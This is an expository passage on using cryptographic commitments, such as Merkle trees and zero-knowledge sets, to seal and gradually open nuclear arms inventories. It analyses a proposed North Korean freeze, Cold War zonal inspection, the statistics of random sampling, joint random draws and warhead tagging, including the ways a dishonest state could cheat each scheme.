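alinush (2023), in *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves*, argues against sorting as a way to prove absence. For a sealed inventory, one danger is that the inspector can't see whether the host really sorted the list. A dishonest host could arrange it as 1042, 1187, 1350, 1822, 1200. It could "prove" that 1200 is absent by opening positions 2 and 3, and later prove that it is present by opening position 5. It could hide a duplicate in the same way. Only the last two entries are out of order, so in a list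 of a million, an inspector who checked 1,000 neighbouring pairs at random would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding the mistake.

A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the inspector that a statement about sealed data is true without showing the data, could fix this. The host could prove that each serial number is larger than the one before when it publishes the root. Perry already uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a change to one warhead's record follows agreed rules, but a proof covering a million entries would take much more computation. The software project page *non membership tree* describes a related method for checking whether a digital credential has been revoked. The holder proves that the credential's identifier lies between two neighbouring entries without showing either of them. The project hasn't implemented this method.

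A sparse Merkle tree again has one leaf for every possible entry. Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters (2016) define it as a tree with a leaf for every possible output of a hash function, which means 2^256 leaves for a 256-bit hash. The host hashes a serial number and uses the resulting 256 bits as the path to its leaf, just as it used 18 bits on the map.

This tree is too large to store in full, but nearly all of it is empty. If every empty leaf has the same value, all empty branches of the same height have the same hash, and the host can compute these 256 standard hashes once. It then computes only the hashes on the paths to real entries. For a million entries, this takes at most 256 million hashes, or less than three seconds on the earlier machine. A proof formally needs 256 hashes, but the inspector already knows the standard ones, so the host sends only the 20 or so that differ. Dahlberg and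 colleagues report that their method can generate a proof of presence or absence in under four milliseconds.

Each serial number has only one leaf in a sparse tree, so the host can't list it twice. The host also can't put entries in the wrong order, because the hash determines where each one goes. But the tree is less private than the map, because its empty leaves no longer have their own salts. An absence proof reveals which nearby branches are empty, though it doesn't reveal any neighbouring serial numbers. An inspector with a list of suspected serial numbers can hash them and cross off any that fall in those branches. The number of non-standard hashes in a proof also roughly indicates how many entries there are.

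Zero-knowledge sets, described by Micali, Rabin and Kilian in 2003, avoid these leaks. Philippe and colleagues suggest them for spaces too large for a full grid. The host commits to a set of serial numbers and can then prove whether any particular number is in it, without revealing anything about the other numbers or how many the set contains.

The method uses two kinds of commitment that look the same to the inspector. The host can open an ordinary commitment only to its original content, but can open a flexible one to anything. It can't prove that a flexible commitment is ordinary. The host places a flexible commitment at the top of each empty branch, and makes up the part of the branch below it only when the inspector asks about a number there. To prove that a number is present, the host must show that every commitment on its path is ordinary, so it can't invent an entry in an empty branch.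 It also can't deny a real entry, because the commitments on that path are ordinary and open only to their original content.

Plain hash functions can't provide flexible commitments, so the host and inspector have to use more elaborate mathematics. They also have to agree on public random values that neither side controls. A host that chose these values alone could secretly make every commitment flexible and then deny entries it had sealed.

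## Opening the declaration in stages

Most agreements would require the host to open many entries, in an order and at a pace that both sides had agreed on in advance. This is called staged disclosure.

The parties have to choose how much of the declaration the host opens in each step. If they open it by item, the host shows a single line, such as the one for warhead 4. If they open it by area, the host shows every line for one air base, province or zone. If they open it by layer, the host shows part of a line now and the rest later. For example, the host might first reveal that the second air base has a weapons bunker, and give the number of warheads in it only before a visit.

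Opening one item reveals the least, but it tells the inspector little about the rest of the bunker. If the host opens only line 4 and the inspector finds three containers, the other two may be on lines that are still sealed. If the host opens the whole area, every container in the bunker must have an open line, so the host can no longer claim that extra containers are on sealed ones. Areas are also easy to prove on the North Korean grid. A north-south strip 32 minutes of longitude wide, or about 28 miles, forms its own branch of the tree, so the host can open it by showing every leaf in the strip and four other hashes.

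### Layers within one entry

Philippe and colleagues give an example of a layered entry for a hypothetical weapons storage site. It consists of one message sealed inside another:

```
m1   = warheads, missiles, uranium, plutonium, isotopes
m0   = host's random number, inspector's random number,
       type of facility, coordinates, status, H(m1)
leaf = H(m0)
```

The host opens m0 first, with an inclusion proof. The inspector now knows the location, type and status of the site, and also has H(m1), which reveals nothing yet. Before the inspection, the host sends m1, which gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts and isotopic make-up of the uranium and plutonium. The inspector hashes m1 and compares the result with H(m1). It doesn't need another inclusion proof, because m0 contains H(m1). m1 needs its own salt, or the inspector could guess the quantities and check the guesses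 against H(m1) before the host opened m1.

The host could add more layers. Philippe and colleagues suggest that it could also commit to weapon designs, production records and the movement of items between sites. If m1 contained the hash of a third message, the host would have to open the three messages in order. If m0 instead contained the hashes of several messages, the host could open those messages in any order.

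This design has to reveal an entry's location first, because the entry's place in the map-shaped tree gives its coordinates. But a state that fears a first strike cares more about hiding its sites' coordinates than about hiding the number of warheads in each bunker. It might prefer to open an entry's description, such as "storage site, active, eight warheads", and keep the location sealed until the week of the visit. An unsorted tree would allow this, but the host would lose the map's simple way of proving that the inventory lists nothing at a given point.

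### A freeze in North Korea

Philippe and colleagues wrote their proposal in 2018, when the United States and North Korea were discussing denuclearisation. Under earlier American plans, North Korea would have begun by declaring the location, type and status of every nuclear weapon, along with the facilities that made and stored them. If the talks had then collapsed, the United States would still have known where all the declared weapons and facilities were. The proposal replaces this demand with a series of steps.

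1. **Commit.** North Korea seals a list of all its production, storage and deployment sites for nuclear weapons, missiles and their components, with the inventory of each site. It publishes the root, possibly even before negotiations start.
2. **Freeze.** It stops making weapon components and fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that fuel a nuclear explosion). It puts its existing weapons into monitored storage and agrees not to move anything between sites.
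3. **Open.** It opens the entry for one site and invites American inspectors there.
4. **Inspect and tag.** The inspectors compare the site with the entry and attach a unique identifier to each item that the agreement covers.
5. **Exchange.** The United States makes a concession in return, and North Korea opens the next site. Diplomats call this "action for action".

The freeze limits the arsenal and also keeps the sealed list accurate. Without it, an entry that was true in March could be wrong by June because the army had moved a missile. Satellites could watch for traffic between sites. If a host tried to hide five warheads by showing inspectors five others at one site and the same five again at the next, the inspectors would recognise the tags.

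The parties would still have to agree on who picks the next site. Philippe and colleagues note that random selection would give the United States more confidence, while North Korea might prefer to start with known or less sensitive sites. If the United States suspected a site not on the list, it could ask about that site's coordinates.

With 150 sites, the middle of the range that Philippe and colleagues expect, opening one a month would take twelve and a half years, and opening one a week would take almost three. An agreement would have to survive changes of government in the United States before the inspectors saw everything.

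The diplomacy didn't last that long. President Trump and Kim Jong Un met in Singapore on 12 June 2018, in Hanoi on 27 February 2019 and in the demilitarised zone between the Koreas a few months later. They haven't met since, according to *Why the fourth Trump and Kim Jong Un summit keeps not happening* (Cole, 2026). At one site a month, North Korea would have opened eight sites between the first two summits.

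North Korea now rejects the aim of the talks. In June 2026 it called denuclearisation an "irreversibly finalized" matter (The Korea Times, *N. Korea calls denuclearization an 'irreversibly finalized' matter*, 2026). In November Kim ignored Trump's offer to meet and, days later, called for more nuclear weapons while visiting the plants that make their ingredients (PBS News, *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons*, 2026).

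A freeze still has some support. In September 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, suggested that Washington seek a freeze in return for sanctions relief, instead of demanding immediate elimination. Critics replied that this could mean accepting North Korea as a nuclear state and letting it keep its arsenal. The American, South Korean and Japanese foreign ministers restated the goal of complete denuclearisation at the end of October, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korea, Japan vow ‘complete’ denuclearisation of North Korea*.

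American officials have reportedly considered asking for less. Aktuálně.cz's *Trump zvažoval nečekané ústupky. Kim mu ani nezvedl telefon*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a possible statement that would neither recognise North Korea as a nuclear power nor demand that it give up all its weapons. In exchange, the United States would seek limits on nuclear and missile tests. Such a deal would have little need for a sealed inventory, because other countries can detect most of these tests from outside North Korea.

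The freeze would also be a bigger sacrifice for North Korea now than it would have been in 2018. Aktuálně.cz cites estimates by SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, that North Korea had 20 to 30 warheads in early 2019 and about 60 in January 2026. North Korea has also developed solid-fuel intercontinental missiles that it can store ready to fire and launch from vehicles. These missiles are hard to destroy partly because they can move, but the freeze would require North Korea to keep them at their declared sites.

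### Opening by zone

Arms-control negotiators proposed opening a country to inspection area by area long before anyone suggested sealing the inventory with cryptography. Around 1960, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. *Arms Inspection*, a study from November 1962, summarises the Soviet position as "no more control than there is disarmament" and the American position as "no more disarmament than there is control". To the Soviets, inspecting a full arsenal before cutting it looked like legalised spying. The Americans were unwilling to cut weapons without knowing how many the other side had.

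Louis Sohn, a law professor at Harvard, proposed a compromise that tied inspection to territory. The Harvard Crimson's *Sohn Discusses Arms Control* describes a version in which each country distributes its arms among ten equal territories. The other country then picks one of the ten, and the first country disarms it completely under full inspection.

The choice of zone gives each country a reason to spread its forces fairly evenly, because it could lose most of them at once if it concentrated them in one zone. Sohn argued in 1962 that this could make an advance inventory unnecessary. In another version he published in 1960, each country first handed over its national and regional totals. Inspectors then took up positions on the borders between regions and at the main rail, road and air centres. When they learned which region they would inspect, the country immediately supplied a detailed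 list for that region, which had to roughly match the totals.

The United States adopted a similar plan in its outline of a disarmament treaty, which it presented in Geneva on 18 April 1962. As United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962) sets out, disarmament would have three stages. The first would last three years and cut major weapons by 30 per cent, in three yearly steps. The outline offers zonal inspection as one example of how to check that no country kept more than it was allowed:

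- Each party divides its territory into an agreed number of zones.
- At the start of each yearly step, it declares the total weapons and forces in every zone but keeps their exact locations secret.
- Other parties choose which zone to inspect. The party under inspection and its associates have no say.
- The party then declares the exact locations within that zone, and inspectors search it from the air and on the ground.
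- The zone stays open to further inspection while the inspectors move on to others.

Inspectors would have covered the whole territory by the end of the last stage. No party would have to reveal all its locations at the start, and nobody could count on any zone being left out.

The party writes its detailed list only after it knows which zone the others have chosen. Suppose it has declared 12 missiles in a zone where it has 15. Once the others choose that zone, it can decide which three missiles to leave off the list. By then it may have watched the inspectors search several other zones and learned what they can find from the air, which roads they check and what they miss.

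A commitment would make the party write all its detailed lists before anyone chose a zone. The party would have to decide at once which missiles to omit in each zone, without having seen the inspectors at work. It could still omit three missiles, but it would be more likely to pick ones that the inspectors could find.

The commitment also helps inspectors detect when a listed missile has been moved out of the zone. If the party drives one away, the inspectors will find an empty site where the sealed list places a missile. Under the 1962 plan, the party could have left that missile off its list, which it wrote after the zone was chosen. Neither scheme would detect the removal of a missile that was never on any list, so the inspectors would still need to guard the borders of the zone.

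Under the 1962 plan, everyone would have known how each country spread its forces among its zones. Sealing could also keep each zone's total secret until the host opened that zone, but the inspectors would then have to choose zones without knowing the totals.

Under the outline, each new stage could begin only after a decision that the parties had carried out and verified everything in the stage before. *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (United Nations, 1962) records that the United States attached an amendment on this procedure when it sent the outline to the UN General Assembly in November 1962. A sealed inventory needs a similar rule for each opening. If both sides must agree each time, either can stop the process. If openings follow a fixed calendar, the host may have to continue after the other side has broken its promises. The United States and the Soviet Union never concluded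 the treaty, so nobody has tested zonal inspection on this scale.

### The bargaining argument

Philippe and colleagues believe that their escrow could end a long deadlock between the United States and North Korea. Their argument has five premises:

1. The United States will not settle without a complete declaration at the start.
2. North Korea will not hand over a declaration that the United States can read, because it would serve as a target list if the talks failed.
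3. North Korea can commit to a declaration without showing it.
4. The United States gains something from a fixed declaration even before reading it.
5. North Korea can open the declaration in parts, and opening one part costs it less than opening everything.

If all five are true, both sides do better with a sealed declaration today than with no declaration. North Korea keeps its secrets for now, and the United States gets a record that North Korea can't later rewrite.

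The cryptography supports the third premise, but the argument depends more on the fourth. That premise is based on the National Academies committee's point that a state making an early declaration must decide then whether to be truthful. If North Korea has left an enrichment plant off the sealed list, it can't add the plant when the Americans start asking pointed questions.

But the United States can't use the list to count warheads or plan inspections until North Korea opens it. Philippe and colleagues write that a short message on a piece of paper would "fulfill a U.S. demand" for a comprehensive declaration. That claim seems too generous, since the American plans asked for a declaration that officials could read and check. A sealed declaration gives the United States a promise of information, and the value of that promise depends on whether North Korea keeps opening entries.

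The argument still supports a more modest conclusion, that a sealed declaration may make compromise easier. North Korea can only accept or refuse a demand for a full declaration. With a sealed declaration, the two sides can bargain over how many sites to open this year and what to give in return, and they can settle on a number between their opening positions.

The second premise may no longer describe the main obstacle. In its 2026 statements, North Korea rejects disarmament itself, and a better way to protect its list of sites doesn't address that objection. Sealing can help only when a state is willing to make a deal but fears what the declaration would expose.

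### When the host stops opening entries

The host can open the first few sites, collect its rewards and refuse to continue. The commitment prevents the host from changing the remaining entries but doesn't force the host to reveal them. The host might refuse because an entry is false or because it has become more afraid of an attack, and the inspector can't tell which.

To make refusal harder, the host could place its openings (the entries and their salts) in ordinary escrow with outside custodians, who would release them if the host refused without good reason. The host wouldn't have to trust any single custodian. With secret sharing, it can split each opening among five custodians so that any three can rebuild it, but any two learn nothing about it.

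Custody brings back some of the danger that sealing removed. If American intelligence got into the files of three custodians, it would have the entire target list. The host could limit the damage by depositing only the openings for the next year. A small, isolated state might also struggle to name five custodians that both it and the United States trusted.

A dishonest host could also deposit nonsense. The custodians could rebuild an opening from the pieces and check it against the root, but they would have to read the entry to do so. Zero-knowledge proofs could let the host show that the pieces match the root without revealing the entry, though this would take more computation. Custody would also help an honest host that lost its own salts, because the sites could still be opened using the deposited copy.

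The parties can also agree on penalties for refusal. The easiest is to reward each opening separately, so that the host loses the reward for any site it refuses to open. Equal rewards would work badly. Suppose the deal covers 20 sites and each opening earns 5 per cent of the total sanctions relief. The host can open the 15 least sensitive sites and receive 75 per cent of the relief. If it then refuses to open the five sites it most wants to protect, it forfeits only the other 25 per cent.

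Saving half of the relief for the last five sites would give the host more reason to finish. But the host would then have to reveal most of its sites for only half of the relief, and trust the United States to grant the rest. If other parties chose the order, the host couldn't leave all the sensitive sites until the end, so stopping early would protect fewer of them.

An agreement could also treat repeated refusals as a breach. Alva Myrdal, a Swedish disarmament negotiator, proposed in 1976 that if a country ignored several challenges to clear itself of suspicion, the other parties should gain the right to withdraw from the treaty. That threat would deter a host only if it wanted to keep the treaty, so the parties would also need penalties that matter outside it, such as the return of sanctions. They should also allow for emergencies, perhaps by letting the host postpone a few openings each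 year.

### What remains if the talks fail

Each time North Korea reveals the location of a site in exchange for sanctions relief, it permanently gives up that secret. The United States could restore the sanctions in a day, leaving North Korea with neither the secret nor the relief.

Staging limits this loss to the entries the host has already opened. If talks collapse after 15 of 150 sites, the other 135 stay sealed. Starting with sites that foreign governments already know reduces the loss further. Philippe and Mian, in *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*, argue that most facilities in existing weapon programmes are already known from public sources and satellite images. If so, opening their entries does the host little harm, but the inspector also learns less, so the early openings would be weak evidence that the host will be honest about its secret sites.

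The host could try to recover some secrecy by moving its weapons after the talks failed. This would help with warheads and mobile missiles but not with reactors or enrichment plants. Under the freeze, the host couldn't move anything during the talks, so an adversary that attacked on the day they collapsed would find everything still in place. The agreement could give the host a period to move its weapons after either side withdrew, though nothing would force an attacker to wait.

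In 1960, Henry Kissinger suggested another precaution for larger forces. Inspectors would count the weapons in different regions at different times, and only weapons in the region under inspection would have to stay in place. Weapons elsewhere could keep moving, so the other side would never know where all of them were. This suits a large country with many mobile weapons better than a freeze does, but it requires inspectors between regions to catch weapons moving between counted and uncounted regions.

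### Guessing the sealed entries from the open ones

Philippe and colleagues say that the host can reveal one site without compromising the others. The other sites' hashes do stay secure, but an analyst can learn about those sites without breaking any hashes.

Suppose the United States has satellite pictures of 400 places that might be weapon stores, and 30 of them really are. North Korea reveals ten of the stores, and all ten have a double fence, a rail spur and the same kind of bunker door. If only 50 of the 400 places have these features, the other 20 stores are probably among the remaining 40. An analyst who picks one of those 40 at random has about a 50 per cent chance of finding a store that is still sealed, up from about 5 per cent when picking from all the unrevealed places.

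Serial numbers can reveal the size of the arsenal. If a factory numbers its warheads 1, 2, 3 and so on, and inspectors see a random sample of k warheads whose highest number is m, a standard estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. If they see five warheads and the highest number is 48, the estimate is about 57. The inspectors need a unique number on each item, but it doesn't have to be the factory's, so the host could cover the original numbers and let the inspectors attach randomly numbered tags.

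The order of openings can also give information away. If the host chooses the order, the sites it leaves until last are probably the ones it values most. A random order removes this clue.

The host can't prevent all such guessing, because inspectors have to see real sites. Before it signs, it can estimate the risk by giving its own analysts the first ten openings and asking them to find the other stores. If they find most of them, opening by item offers less protection than the number of sealed entries suggests, and the host might do better to open one whole region whose sites look different from those elsewhere.

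### Commitments made under pressure

A state that faces sanctions or threats may publish a root just to end the pressure. Producing a root takes almost no effort, and nobody can tell from the root alone whether it came from a true list, a false one, or no list at all. The short message that Philippe and colleagues imagine North Korean diplomats bringing to negotiations could be 64 random characters, and the American side couldn't tell.

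The inspector can rule out a random string by asking the host to open a few entries when it commits. A host that had chosen the root at random couldn't produce an inclusion proof for any entry. The entries could be for well-known sites, such as the main nuclear complex at Yongbyon, so the host would reveal little. But these openings wouldn't show that the host had filled in the rest of the tree honestly. The inspector depends on later openings and visits for that, and on the host's fear that they will expose a false list.

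A host may also disown a list that it sealed under threat. International law treats a treaty as void if one side obtained it through an unlawful threat or use of force, and a new government could claim that the sealed declaration is void for the same reason. It still couldn't open the old root to a different list, but it could offer a new root and refuse to open the old one, which would leave the inspector in the same position as after any other refusal. The agreement could require the host to open entries under both roots, as it would after a change of hash function.

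Pressure is less of a problem when a state has chosen to disarm. A nuclear-armed state that joined the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, for example, would have others verify that it had ended its programme. Philippe and Mian suggest that such a state could document the whole history of its programme at the outset, commit to the digital records and open them later as required.

South Africa dismantled its small nuclear arsenal in secret before revealing that the programme had existed. Philippe and Mian note that its archives were key to checking whether its declaration of nuclear material was complete. If South Africa had sealed those records during the dismantling, it could also have proved that nobody rewrote them between then and the inspectors' arrival.

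## Checking opened entries by random inspection

The hash proves that line 4 is the entry the host sealed, but inspectors have to visit the second air base to find out whether the entry is true. They can't do this for thousands of entries, so they check a sample and draw a conclusion about the rest.

Suppose an inventory has N entries, of which d are false, and the inspector checks n different entries picked at random. The first one is true with probability (N − d)/N. If it is, N − 1 entries remain, of which N − d − 1 are true, and so on. Multiplying the n fractions gives the chance that every checked entry is true. Subtracting that from 1 gives P, the chance of catching at least one false entry:

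```
P = 1 − (N−d)/N × (N−d−1)/(N−1) × … × (N−d−n+1)/(N−n+1)
```

If only line 4 of the four-line inventory is false, an inspector who checks two lines catches it with probability 1 − 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2.

When the sample is a small part of the inventory, the fractions are nearly equal and P is close to 1 − (1 − d/N)^n. This depends on the share of false entries, d/N, but not on N itself.

| Entries | False entries | Share false | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance |
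|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 258 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 294 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 2,990 |

Going from 10,000 entries to a million adds only five checks if the share of false entries stays the same, which is encouraging for a register of AI chips that could be that large. If the share is ten times smaller, the inspector needs ten times as many checks. As a rule of thumb, the inspector can estimate the number of checks by dividing 3 by the share of false entries, which gives 300 for 1 per cent and 3,000 for 0.1 per cent.

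Small inventories benefit much less from random inspection. If a single false entry among 1,000 would matter, the inspector has to check 950 entries for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If North Korea sealed 150 sites and five entries were false, inspectors would need to visit 67 sites for the same chance of finding at least one. At one site a month, that would take more than five and a half years, and North Korea would have revealed nearly half its sites.

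### How a host can make sampling harder

A host can lower the share of false entries by concentrating its cheating in fewer places. The National Research Council committee imagined 500 bunkers with ten declared weapons in each, where the host had secretly doubled the number in 100 of them. If each entry describes one bunker, a fifth of the entries are false, and checking ten random bunkers gives a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation. But the committee notes that a bunker may hold up to two dozen weapons. By filling bunkers to that limit, the host could hide the same 1,000 extra weapons in 72 bunkers, and the inspectors' chance of finding a violation would fall to 79 per cent.

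If each entry described one weapon instead, the extra weapons would have no entries, so sampling the entries could never select them. Inspectors might still notice them while visiting a bunker to check something else.

The formula also assumes that the inspector draws each entry separately from the whole list. To save travel, an inspector might prefer to check everything at a few sites. Suppose a host has 100 sites with 100 entries each, and all 100 false entries are at one site. Checking every entry at three random sites takes 300 checks but gives only a 3 per cent chance of catching the host. Drawing 300 entries at random from the whole list gives a 95 per cent chance.

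Inspectors must also be able to recognise a false entry. If they miss a convincing dummy half the time, they need about 600 checks instead of 300. Radiation measurements can help, but they are more intrusive than counting containers. *Monitoring Regimes & Technologies for All-Warhead Agreements* (Glaser, 2020) describes a regime in which inspectors would measure weapons before dismantlement to confirm that they are real, and perhaps also measure randomly selected weapons earlier in their life cycle.

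### What a clean sample says about the host

A 95 per cent chance of catching a cheat is different from being 95 per cent sure that the host is honest. The second figure also depends on what the inspector believed beforehand. The National Research Council committee gives the formula

```
new belief = old belief / (1 − P × (1 − old belief))
```

where "belief" is the probability that the host is complying. Take the ten bunkers again, for which P is 0.895. An inspector who was 90 per cent sure of the host before ten clean inspections should be about 99 per cent sure afterwards. One who started at only 10 per cent should be at about 51 per cent, which is hardly enough to base a treaty on.

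Both results apply only to cheating on the scale the committee assumed. If the host had overfilled five bunkers instead of 100, ten inspections would have about a 90% chance of missing all five.

### Who picks the entries

These figures don't hold if the host picks the entries. A host with 100 false entries among 10,000 can open 9,900 true ones before it has to show a false one. The inspector would then know that those 9,900 are true but almost nothing about the last 100. The same problem arises if North Korea starts with well-known sites. The two sides could compromise by letting the host choose which region comes first and drawing the sites within it at random.

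Letting a host refuse even a few openings can make random inspection ineffective. If 1 per cent of a million entries are false, a random sample of 299 will contain about three false ones on average. A host that may refuse three openings without explanation could hide every false entry in the sample about 65 per cent of the time. Letting the host postpone an opening is safer than letting it refuse, as long as it can't use the delay to make the entry true.

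Inspectors may also want to choose some entries themselves. The National Research Council committee notes that they can do better than chance if they have intelligence about a suspicious site. They can also concentrate on places with the most room for cheating, such as bunkers declared almost empty. In a sealed inventory, they may not know which entries describe such places, though on the North Korean map they can ask about a particular place. An agreement could allow both random and chosen checks, but the formula applies only to entries drawn at random.

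Points drawn at random from the map would rarely be sites, because nearly all of them are empty. The host could therefore also seal a numbered list of its sites, in shuffled order, and the parties could draw from that. Whenever the host opened a line on the list, it would also open the matching point on the map, so the inspector could check that the two agreed.

### A draw that neither side controls

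If the list of hashes is shuffled, the inspector can choose entries by number. The host has little to fear from this, since the numbers don't show what the entries contain. But the host might suspect that the inspector has stolen part of the list, and other countries might suspect that the inspector is going easy on an ally. Drawing the numbers jointly addresses both concerns.

The host must publish the root before the draw. Otherwise it could wait to see which positions came up and put true entries there. The two sides can then draw one of 10,000 entries as follows:

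1. The host secretly picks a random number from 0 to 9,999, say 7,315, and the inspector picks another, say 4,902.
2. Each side publishes a commitment to its number.
3. Once both commitments are public, each side opens its own.
4. They add the numbers, giving 12,217, and keep the remainder after dividing by 10,000, which is 2,217. They add 1, because the list starts at 1, and the host opens entry 2,218.

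If either side picks its number at random, every entry is equally likely to be chosen, whatever the other side does. Without the commitments, the side that revealed its number second could choose it to select any entry it liked. To draw 299 entries at once, the parties can each pick a much longer random number, combine the two, and hash the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on. They then turn each hash into an entry's position and skip repeats.

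The host must not be able to copy the inspector's commitment. Otherwise, it could wait for the inspector to open the commitment and then open its own copy with the same number. The two numbers would always add up to an even number, so the draw would always land on an odd-numbered entry, and the host could have put its false entries at even positions. To prevent this, each side includes its name in the message it commits to.

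The side that opens second knows the result first, so a host that opens second and dislikes the sample can claim a technical fault and ask for a new draw. Even if each sample had a 95 per cent chance of catching a violation, a host that could restart at will would have a better than even chance of getting a harmless sample within 14 attempts. The host should therefore open first, and the agreement should treat a failure to open as a failed inspection.

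A public source of random numbers removes the need for the exchange. The parties name the source and the exact time of the draw in advance, and the host publishes its root before that time. Anyone can then calculate which entries the draw selected.

### Showing empty missile silos without a treaty partner

A state can use a public draw even if no other state has agreed to inspect it. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, a study that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in September of that year, imagine a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in its 300 silos. It would prove this twice a year by showing that a randomly chosen silo is empty:

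1. The state publishes the names and coordinates of all 300 silos.
2. It makes a private list of 200 empty silos and publishes a salted hash of each line.
3. At a set time on the day before the demonstration, a public beacon at the University of Chile issues a random number. It draws on sources such as earthquake signals and data from Santiago's public transport.
4. A published formula turns this into two line numbers. The state opens both lines, and the random number also decides which of the two silos it must show.
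5. The next day, the state opens that silo for commercial satellites to photograph.

In the study's example, the draw picks lines 138 and 142, and then silo D-96 from line 138. The state could use the EuroMillions lottery instead of the beacon.

Satellites may struggle to see whether there is a missile deep inside a silo, even with the door open. Patton and Podvig suggest lighting the interior or also using radar satellites. The state could also leave the door open for a long time, which would suggest the silo is empty, since a state would be unlikely to expose a missile and its warheads to the weather. Or it could livestream the opening and paint a pattern beside the silo, which satellites could later find to confirm the location. The study outlines a field experiment to test these methods but reports no results.

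The sampling is weaker than the rest of the design. If the state keeps 150 missiles instead of 100, only 150 silos are empty, so 50 of the 200 lines must be false. Each demonstration has a 25 per cent chance of exposing a false line, and reaching a 95 per cent chance takes 11 demonstrations, or about five and a half years. If the state showed both silos each time, six demonstrations would be enough.

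Patton and Podvig argue that a violation of this size is implausible because the state would have to carry out 100 loading and unloading operations every six months. It would need that many only if it removed all 50 extra missiles before each demonstration. A state willing to risk a 25 per cent chance of exposure could leave them where they are.

It might not have to take that risk. The study concludes that a day's notice is too short to empty a silo, but it estimates that removing the warheads takes at least several hours and removing the missile several more, so a well-prepared crew might manage it. To prevent this, the state could hold the draw closer to the demonstration, or observers could watch the silo between the two.

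The state could also avoid false lines by listing 50 of its 150 empty silos twice, and every demonstration would then succeed. The study has the state open two lines so that observers might spot a duplicate, but acknowledges that the chance is small. For 50 duplicated silos, it is about 0.25 per cent per draw. If the state kept the same list for ten years, observers comparing all the opened lines would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding a duplicate. But the study allows the state to issue a new list whenever it likes, so that missiles can move, and observers can't find duplicates by comparing lines opened from different lists.

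A zero-knowledge proof could show that all 200 lines name different silos. The state could instead seal one line for each of the 300 silos, marked "empty" or "loaded", which would also rule out duplicates. But about a third of the draws would then reveal a loaded silo, which the state may not want.

The design also reveals more than Patton and Podvig estimate. They count 20 empty silos disclosed after ten years, but the state opens two lines each time, so it could disclose up to 40. The salts in their example have only ten digits. With 300 possible silos, there are 3 trillion combinations, and trying them all would take about eight hours at 100 million hashes a second. A real list would need much longer salts, and full hashes instead of the eight characters shown in the example.

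### Counting warheads without tagging them

In *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification*, Glaser and Philippe (2017) propose using a sealed list to check a limit on the total number of warheads. The host would open selected entries, and inspectors would compare them with what they found on site, without tagging any weapons.

If the inspector chooses Site C from Glaser's example list of 16 items, the host opens the four entries for that site. The site stands down as soon as the inspector names it, as the National Research Council committee recommends. No weapons move, no transport vehicles enter or leave, and bunker doors stay closed until the inspection. The inspector should then find exactly four warheads. A fifth would have no entry, and finding only three would mean that one entry was false.

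The inspector knows that the list has no more entries than the treaty's warhead limit. If the host keeps more warheads than the limit at its declared sites, at least one site must have more warheads than entries. Suppose there are 20 sites and only one has a surplus. Visiting one random site has a 5 per cent chance of finding it, and reaching a 95 per cent chance takes 59 visits, with the site drawn afresh each time. If inspectors visit five sites per round, 11 rounds are enough.

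The method avoids some of the problems that tags cause for the host. DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017) explain in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* that a host may worry that a tag will affect a weapon's safety or performance. Inspectors who recognise a weapon by its tag at different sites can also work out how the host moves its arsenal.

### One warhead shown at two sites

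Without tags, however, inspectors can't always tell whether they have seen a warhead before. DeLand and colleagues point out that counting everything works only if inspectors count at every site at nearly the same time.

The host with the four-line list could exploit this. It hides warhead 4 in the shed. On Monday, inspectors visit the first air base and find two warheads, as listed on lines 1 and 2. After they leave, the host drives warhead 2 to the second base and changes the number on its container to 4. On Thursday, the inspectors find two warheads there as well. Every opened line has matched, even though warhead 4 is still in the shed. With ten sites declared to hold ten warheads each, a host could hide 90 of its 100 warheads and drive the other ten from site to site ahead of the inspectors.

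A freeze on movement would stop this, but it would have to cover every site from the first inspection to the last. A stand-down at the first base ends when the inspectors leave, which is when warhead 2 is moved. The North Korean plan includes such a freeze, but an arsenal in normal use can't go years without moving warheads, because they need maintenance.

Inspectors could instead visit both bases on the same day. With many sites, they could visit a random few at once, but they would also have to give little notice. Suppose two of 20 sites share one set of warheads, and inspectors draw five sites to visit together. If the host has time to move the warheads after the draw, inspectors will catch it only if they draw both sites, which has a 1 in 19 chance. If the host doesn't have time, they will catch it whenever they draw the site that is missing its warheads, which has a 1 in 4 chance.

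Unique identifiers, which the North Korean plan also uses, work even if months pass between visits. The tag must be hard to copy and impossible to move to another weapon without leaving a trace. A painted serial number isn't enough, because the host can repaint it. If the inspector issues exactly as many tags as the treaty allows warheads, then, as DeLand and colleagues put it, tagging turns a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items. One untagged warhead is then evidence of a violation, even if inspectors don't know the total.

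DeLand and colleagues revived the "Buddy Tag", an idea from Sandia National Laboratories in the early 1990s, for hosts that refuse to have anything attached to a warhead. The tag is a sealed box, and the host keeps one near each warhead it has declared. When the inspector announces a visit, the host switches on the boxes at that site. A motion sensor in each box shows whether anyone has since moved it more than about a metre, so the host can't bring in boxes from elsewhere to cover extra warheads. The team built a prototype, and its sensor alone cost several thousand dollars.

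Buddy Tags wouldn't expose the trick with warhead 2. The box for warhead 4 could stay still at the second base all week, and on Thursday the inspectors would count two boxes and two warheads. They would catch the host only if they noticed the truck arriving. Buddy Tags can therefore help enforce an upper limit, but if the host has promised to dismantle all four warheads, the inspectors need identifiers that stay on the weapons.

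## Detecting items left out of the declaration

Inspectors who sample entries from a declaration can only check items that have entries. Suppose the host with the four-line list puts the real warhead 4 back in its bunker, so that all four lines are true. It then builds a fifth warhead, keeps it in the shed and doesn't list it. Every line the inspector checks will match its container, so the chance of catching the host is zero even if the inspector checks all four.

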